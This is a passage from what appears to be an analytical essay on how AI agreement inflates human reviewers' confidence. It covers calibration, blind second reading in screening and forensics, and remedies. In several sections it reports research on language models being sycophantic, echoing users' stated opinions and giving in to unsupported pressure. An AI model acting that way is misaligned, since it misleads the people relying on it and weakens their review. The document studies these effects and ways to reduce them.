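When faults are rare, the usual measures can make serious overconfidence look trivial. Suppose reviewers approve 10,000 changes with an average confidence of 99.9%, which implies that about 10 are faulty. If 100 are actually faulty, the overconfidence gap is only 0.9 points and the calibration term about 0.00008, but faults are ten times as common as the reviewers believe. When reviewers set their checking time by their confidence, the number of extra faults that get through depends on that ratio, not on the gap.

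A more useful figure for rare faults is

fault ratio = actual number of faults / number of faults that the confidence reports imply

The implied number of faulty changes is the sum of 1 − f over the approved changes, where f is the reviewer's stated probability that a change has no fault. Few people can say whether they are 99% or 99.9% sure, so it may work better to ask reviewers how many of 1,000 similar changes they would expect to be faulty. Estimating a true fault rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 cases, more than a small team can re-review quickly. The team can use seeded faults to test whether the AI's approval reduces detection, but not to estimate how common natural faults are.

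### Reviewers who know about the test

Reviewers who know that some changes contain planted faults may read all of them more carefully. If this affects cases with and without AI advice equally, the difference between them will still be informative. But if reviewers check everything thoroughly, the AI's agreement will do little to reduce their checking, and the measured loss will be smaller than in ordinary review.

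Asking for confidence can have a similar effect, since it prompts people to question their judgment. Organizations can limit this effect by asking about only a random sample of changes, and can detect it by comparing checking times logged before, during and after the test. If reviewers spent eighteen minutes on each change during the test week and twelve the week before, the test results reflect more careful review than usual. Delayed outcomes from ordinary weeks provide another check, because reviewers were working as usual when they made those decisions.

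### Tasks without a clear right answer

Measuring calibration requires a standard of correctness, and many reviews have none that everyone accepts. The blood-cell study treated the unanimous classification of three specialists as the truth. This standard is dependable, but it excludes cells on which the specialists disagreed, which may be the cases where a reviewer's confidence matters most in practice. A reviewer scored against human coders' labels, as Yorke's AI setups were, might be well calibrated about which labels the coders would choose and still be wrong about the right topic for a question.

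One solution is to ask reviewers how confident they are in something that people can check. An editor who approves an AI-written summary could estimate the chance that at least four of five colleagues, working separately and without seeing the AI's opinion, would approve it too, rather than the chance that it is "good". Over many summaries, the editor's estimates can be compared with how often the colleagues did approve. The editor could also give a separate confidence level for each of the summary's factual statements, which someone can check against the original document.

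If no such prediction fits the task, researchers can still measure whether agreement made people more confident and whether they then checked less, but they can't calculate an overconfidence gap.

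## Ways to keep a reviewer's confidence in line with accuracy

The billing reviewer may be too confident because the model copied the reviewer's opinion, because the two share a blind spot, or because the reviewer gives too much weight to agreement that is real evidence. A remedy for one cause may not address the others. A remedy that only makes people less sure can lead them to abandon right answers.

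### Keeping the two judgments apart

If the reviewer and the AI each record a verdict before seeing the other's, neither can copy the other.

When the AI gives a second opinion, hiding the reviewer's verdict from it matters more than having the reviewer record that verdict first. The billing reviewer had reached a verdict before opening the chat, so writing it down would have changed nothing. The problem was that the reviewer revealed it to the AI by writing "this looks fine to me". If the AI repeats the reviewer's verdict half the time, its agreement justifies 78% confidence rather than 90%, whether or not the reviewer recorded the verdict first.

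*Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how much a prompt's wording affects sycophancy. The researchers gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same claims about hobbies, relationships and health, either as yes-or-no questions or as statements. AI graders found almost no sycophancy in the replies to questions, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than "I believe", which drew more than a plain statement. The prompts had no clear factual answers, so the effect may differ in code review.

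The safest request therefore contains only the code and a neutral question. A note attached to the change, such as "tested, works", can still reveal an opinion. Withholding everything the reviewer thinks may also leave out useful facts, such as that another program handles refunds. The reviewer can include those facts without giving a verdict.

Medicine and forensic science have the same problem with human second opinions. In English breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and the software can hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared hidden and visible decisions in the records of 1.12 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. These disagreements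 are useful because they send the case to arbitration.

Seeing the first reader's all-clear had no such effect. Among women attending their first screening, second readers recalled about 2.3% of those the first reader had cleared, whether or not they could see that decision. This is mildly reassuring for reviewers who see an AI's all-clear, but cancer is so rare in screening that the average could look the same even if some cases were missed.

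Hiding the first reader's decision from the second added few disagreements to resolve, raising the overall disagreement rate only from 3.37% to 3.57%. The benefit was also modest. Among women recalled after any arbitration, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader worked blind, compared with 20.6% when the second reader could see the first decision, and the cancer detection rate did not differ significantly. Part of the difference may come from differences between screening centers, since most used only one of the two arrangements. First readers, whom the second reader's decision could not have influenced, also recalled fewer women when the second reader worked blind.

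Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study that found a larger benefit from blind reading in a program that did not arbitrate disagreements. Double reading caught 83% of cancers when the second reader worked blind and 76% otherwise, but blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 mammograms, reports a similar drawback. The second readers recalled another 612 women, which led to 82 more cancer diagnoses and many false alarms.

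Blinding seems to have a larger effect on firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether one gun fired them. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* studied real casework and found that the odds of disagreement were about five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, add that the effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher status. They call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" when it gives the impression that examiners reached the same conclusion independently. But nobody knew the right answers in the casework, so the study can't show whether the extra disagreements caught errors.

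There is less evidence that reviewers need to record a verdict before seeing the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomized trial in which clinicians diagnosed cases with an AI as either a first or a second opinion. Compared with clinicians using conventional resources, the first-opinion group scored about 10 points higher and the second-opinion group about 7 points higher, and the difference between the two AI groups was not significant. Recording a verdict first also has a drawback, because people who have formed their own estimate tend to give advice too little weight.

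### Training people to judge their own confidence

Hiding the reviewer's verdict from the AI doesn't help a reviewer who was already overconfident. In 2024, *Are You Really Sure?* tested three ways to correct overconfidence. In one experiment, 241 people predicted strangers' incomes without AI help. Before rating their confidence, one group had to name details that pointed to the opposite answer and explain why they might be wrong. Another group could bet up to 10 coins on each answer. A third group first made 20 practice predictions, with immediate feedback on their answers and confidence, and then saw a chart comparing the two. A control group only answered and rated their confidence.

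All three methods improved accuracy. Considering the opposite and practicing with feedback also improved calibration, but betting had no significant effect on it. Considering the opposite made the task more mentally demanding. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the two better-calibrated groups did. Organizations therefore can't identify the reviewers who need training by asking them how well calibrated they feel.

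In another experiment, 117 people made predictions with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. Those who had practiced with feedback were better calibrated before seeing the advice, and were right more often both before and after seeing it. They rejected fewer correct suggestions but did not accept significantly fewer wrong ones. When they disagreed with the AI, they were more likely than untrained people to choose whichever answer had the higher confidence. This led to more errors when the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right.

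The people who practiced had also seen the right answers to 20 similar cases, so they may have improved partly by learning about incomes rather than about their own confidence. The later study of blood-cell images also found that practice can improve calibration; its participants practiced with an overly cautious AI.

Neither result shows that people learned how much an AI's agreement should raise their confidence. The billing reviewer could learn to report 70% confidence when they are right 70% of the time, and still jump to 90% when they get agreement from a model that copies their answers half the time. To correct that, the practice cases would need to include the AI's opinion, and the feedback to show how often the reviewer was right when the two agreed.

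### Changing what the AI says

An organization could instruct an AI to argue against every verdict, but these objections would carry no more information than constant agreement. Suppose a reviewer is right on 140 of 200 changes and gives in to one objection in five, whether or not the original verdict was right. The reviewer loses 28 right answers and gains 12, so accuracy falls from 70% to 62%, which is a worse result even if the reviewer's confidence falls too.

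In Batista and Griffiths' number game, people who saw examples chosen to disprove their guesses became less confident, but they were not significantly better at finding the rule than people who saw confirming examples. Their calibration probably still improved, because they had started out overconfident. In Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of three, a single dissenter also made people less confident, but the dissent came from a real difference in predictions rather than an assigned role.

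An objection is more useful when it contains something the reviewer can check. The billing reviewer can do little with "this change may be faulty," but could find the error if told to "try refunding a discounted invoice." People can also benefit from coming up with opposing arguments themselves, as participants in the income experiment did when they had to consider the opposite. Asking an AI for the strongest specific reasons against approval therefore seems more promising than asking it to vote no.

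The AI could also state how uncertain it is, or abstain by giving no advice on some cases. Suppose a model is right on 95% of one half of the changes and 65% of the other half, while the reviewer is right on 70% of both. If the model always answers and gives no sign of its confidence, a reviewer who always follows it will be right 80% of the time. If it answers only on the first half, a reviewer who follows it there and uses their own judgment on the rest will be right 82.5% of the time. The model's agreement would then justify 98% confidence, compared with an average of 90% when it always answers.

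An AI that states its uncertainty could give reviewers the same gain in accuracy, plus some information about the harder half of the cases, but only if they use the figures well. According to *Are You Really Sure?*, showing people an AI's confidence has not consistently improved their decisions.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond when an AI abstains from giving advice. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, answering each one before seeing any advice. The AI advised one group on every decision but gave the other group no advice on two of the middle decisions. The researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

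| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Highest self-rated financial skill (115 people) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among less confident participants was not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis suggests that abstention made the self-rated experts' final answers more accurate. Abstention had no measurable effect on people's confidence in their own first answers, so the experts became more open to advice without becoming less sure of themselves. Wolczynski and colleagues think this was partly because evaluating fewer recommendations tired the experts less.

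The advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. With a less reliable AI, accepting more advice could lead people to adopt more errors. The AI also abstained at random, so the experiment did not test the main benefit of abstention, which is withholding advice that is likely to be wrong.

### Making the model less sycophantic

Reviewers can't always hide their opinions, especially in a long conversation about a piece of work, so it also helps to make the model less sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three open models at each major stage of training and found that sycophancy was typically well established after they had learned to predict text and imitate sample answers, before they were trained on human preferences. Preference training is a suspected cause of sycophancy because raters may reward answers they agree with, but more careful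 raters alone would be unlikely to prevent it if it is already present by then.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to change its answer when given good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested this with four small open models and four sets of questions. After a model answered, they gave it either a user's wrong suggestion without evidence or a reference note with relevant evidence. Before any special training, the models abandoned, on average, 17% to 74% of their right answers after the wrong suggestion, depending on the model. After the note, they corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers.

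The researchers then trained the models to keep their right answers under pressure. Three of the models gave in less often on all four sets of questions. But in nine of those twelve cases, the model also became less likely to correct a mistake when given evidence, either in a reference note or in the user's own claim. Some of these losses were small. In the worst case, a Llama model's rate of giving in fell by 33 points, but its rate of correcting mistakes fell by about 50. The fourth model, which had been the most resistant to pressure, became more likely to give in. Training the models both to keep right answers and to correct mistakes worked better but did not always avoid the trade-off.

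A model might keep objecting to the billing change even after the reviewer has shown it the line of code that handles refunds correctly. A reviewer who gets used to ignoring such objections might also ignore a valid one.

Instructing a model takes fewer resources than training it, but telling it not to be sycophantic has limited success. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that such instructions moderately reduced sycophancy in six models and could backfire. Sycophancy fell almost to zero when the models were told to consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and they still responded to genuine evidence. AISI found that rewriting the user's statement as a question before the model answered worked better than a direct instruction, and worked best when a separate model did the rewriting.

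Both experiments measured the models' answers, not the users' confidence. A model that has stopped echoing opinions may still select one-sided facts.

### Errors that remain without sycophancy

A reviewer and a model can make the same mistakes even when the model isn't sycophantic at all. Suppose both misunderstand refunds, so they are always wrong about the 10% of changes that involve refunds, and they judge the other changes independently. If the reviewer is right about 70% of all changes and the model about 80%, they are right 74% of the time when they agree, compared with 90% if all their errors were independent. They agree on every refund change, and hiding their verdicts from each other can't fix this because neither is influencing the other.

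Fingerprint examiners also make some of the same errors when they work separately. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* looked at cases in which examiners wrongly concluded that two matching prints came from different people. It estimates that a second examiner working blind would contradict 81% of these errors and repeat the other 19%. That 19% is about twice the rate at which examiners made this error on all matching pairs (8.8%), presumably because some pairs are hard for most examiners.

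When the original examiners saw the same prints again months later, they avoided about 70% of their earlier errors. A second look by the same person can therefore catch many mistakes, though in this study a different examiner would have caught more.

To catch shared errors, an organization needs a second check that fails in different ways. For the billing change, that could mean running the new code on past refunds or asking an accountant to calculate several invoices by hand. A second copy of the same model would probably add little. A different kind of check takes more work on each case than hiding a verdict does.

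### Learning from outcomes

Reviewers can learn how much an AI's agreement is worth from feedback on who was right, much as such feedback helped people in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments judge their advisors. Reviewers need separate accuracy figures for the cases where they and the AI agreed, because a model's overall accuracy can hide copying.

One reviewer may not have enough cases to learn from. Over 30 changes where the model agreed with the reviewer, the reviewer would typically be right on about 27 if the model judged independently and 23 if it copied the reviewer's judgment half the time. Chance could easily hide that difference, so teams should pool their results.

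In many jobs, feedback comes late or never. Wolczynski and colleagues note that physicians often don't learn whether their diagnoses were right, and financial advisors may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out. Breast screening programs can at least check which women develop cancer after an all-clear. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes a Dutch plan to introduce blind double reading and automatically record each reader's score so the program could monitor every radiologist. Blind reading makes these records more useful because each score reflects the reader's own judgment.

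Organizations can also create cases with known answers. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues) describes 21 test cases that Dutch police submitted to the Netherlands Forensic Institute in 2015 and 2016, disguised as real casework. The examiners' 53 conclusions could be compared with the known answers. A software team can check its reviews against customer complaints, reversed changes and audits with seeded errors.

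### Which causes the remedies address

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost or risk | Who or what researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the reviewer's verdict from the AI | AI copying the reviewer | Loss of useful context | AI models; human second readers and examiners at work |
| Record the reviewer's verdict first | Reviewer copying the AI | Too little weight on good advice | Clinicians in a trial |
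| Train reviewers' calibration | Misjudging one's own accuracy | Practice time and cases with known answers | Online participants |
| Ask for reasons against approval | Overrating agreement | Doubts about right answers | Online participants who found their own reasons |
| Have the AI abstain when unsure | Overrating weak agreement | Less advice for people who need it | Online participants, with random abstention |
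| Make the model less sycophantic | AI copying the reviewer | Resistance to real evidence | AI models |
| Add a different kind of check | Shared errors | Extra work | Radiologists, with AI as a third reader |
| Give feedback on agreed cases | Overrating agreement | Delay and incomplete outcomes | Laboratory participants, with general feedback |

The best evidence from real review work concerns blinding, but it comes from people checking other people's work. The mammogram and firearms studies measured disagreements and, for mammograms, cancer outcomes, but they did not measure whether anyone's confidence matched their accuracy.
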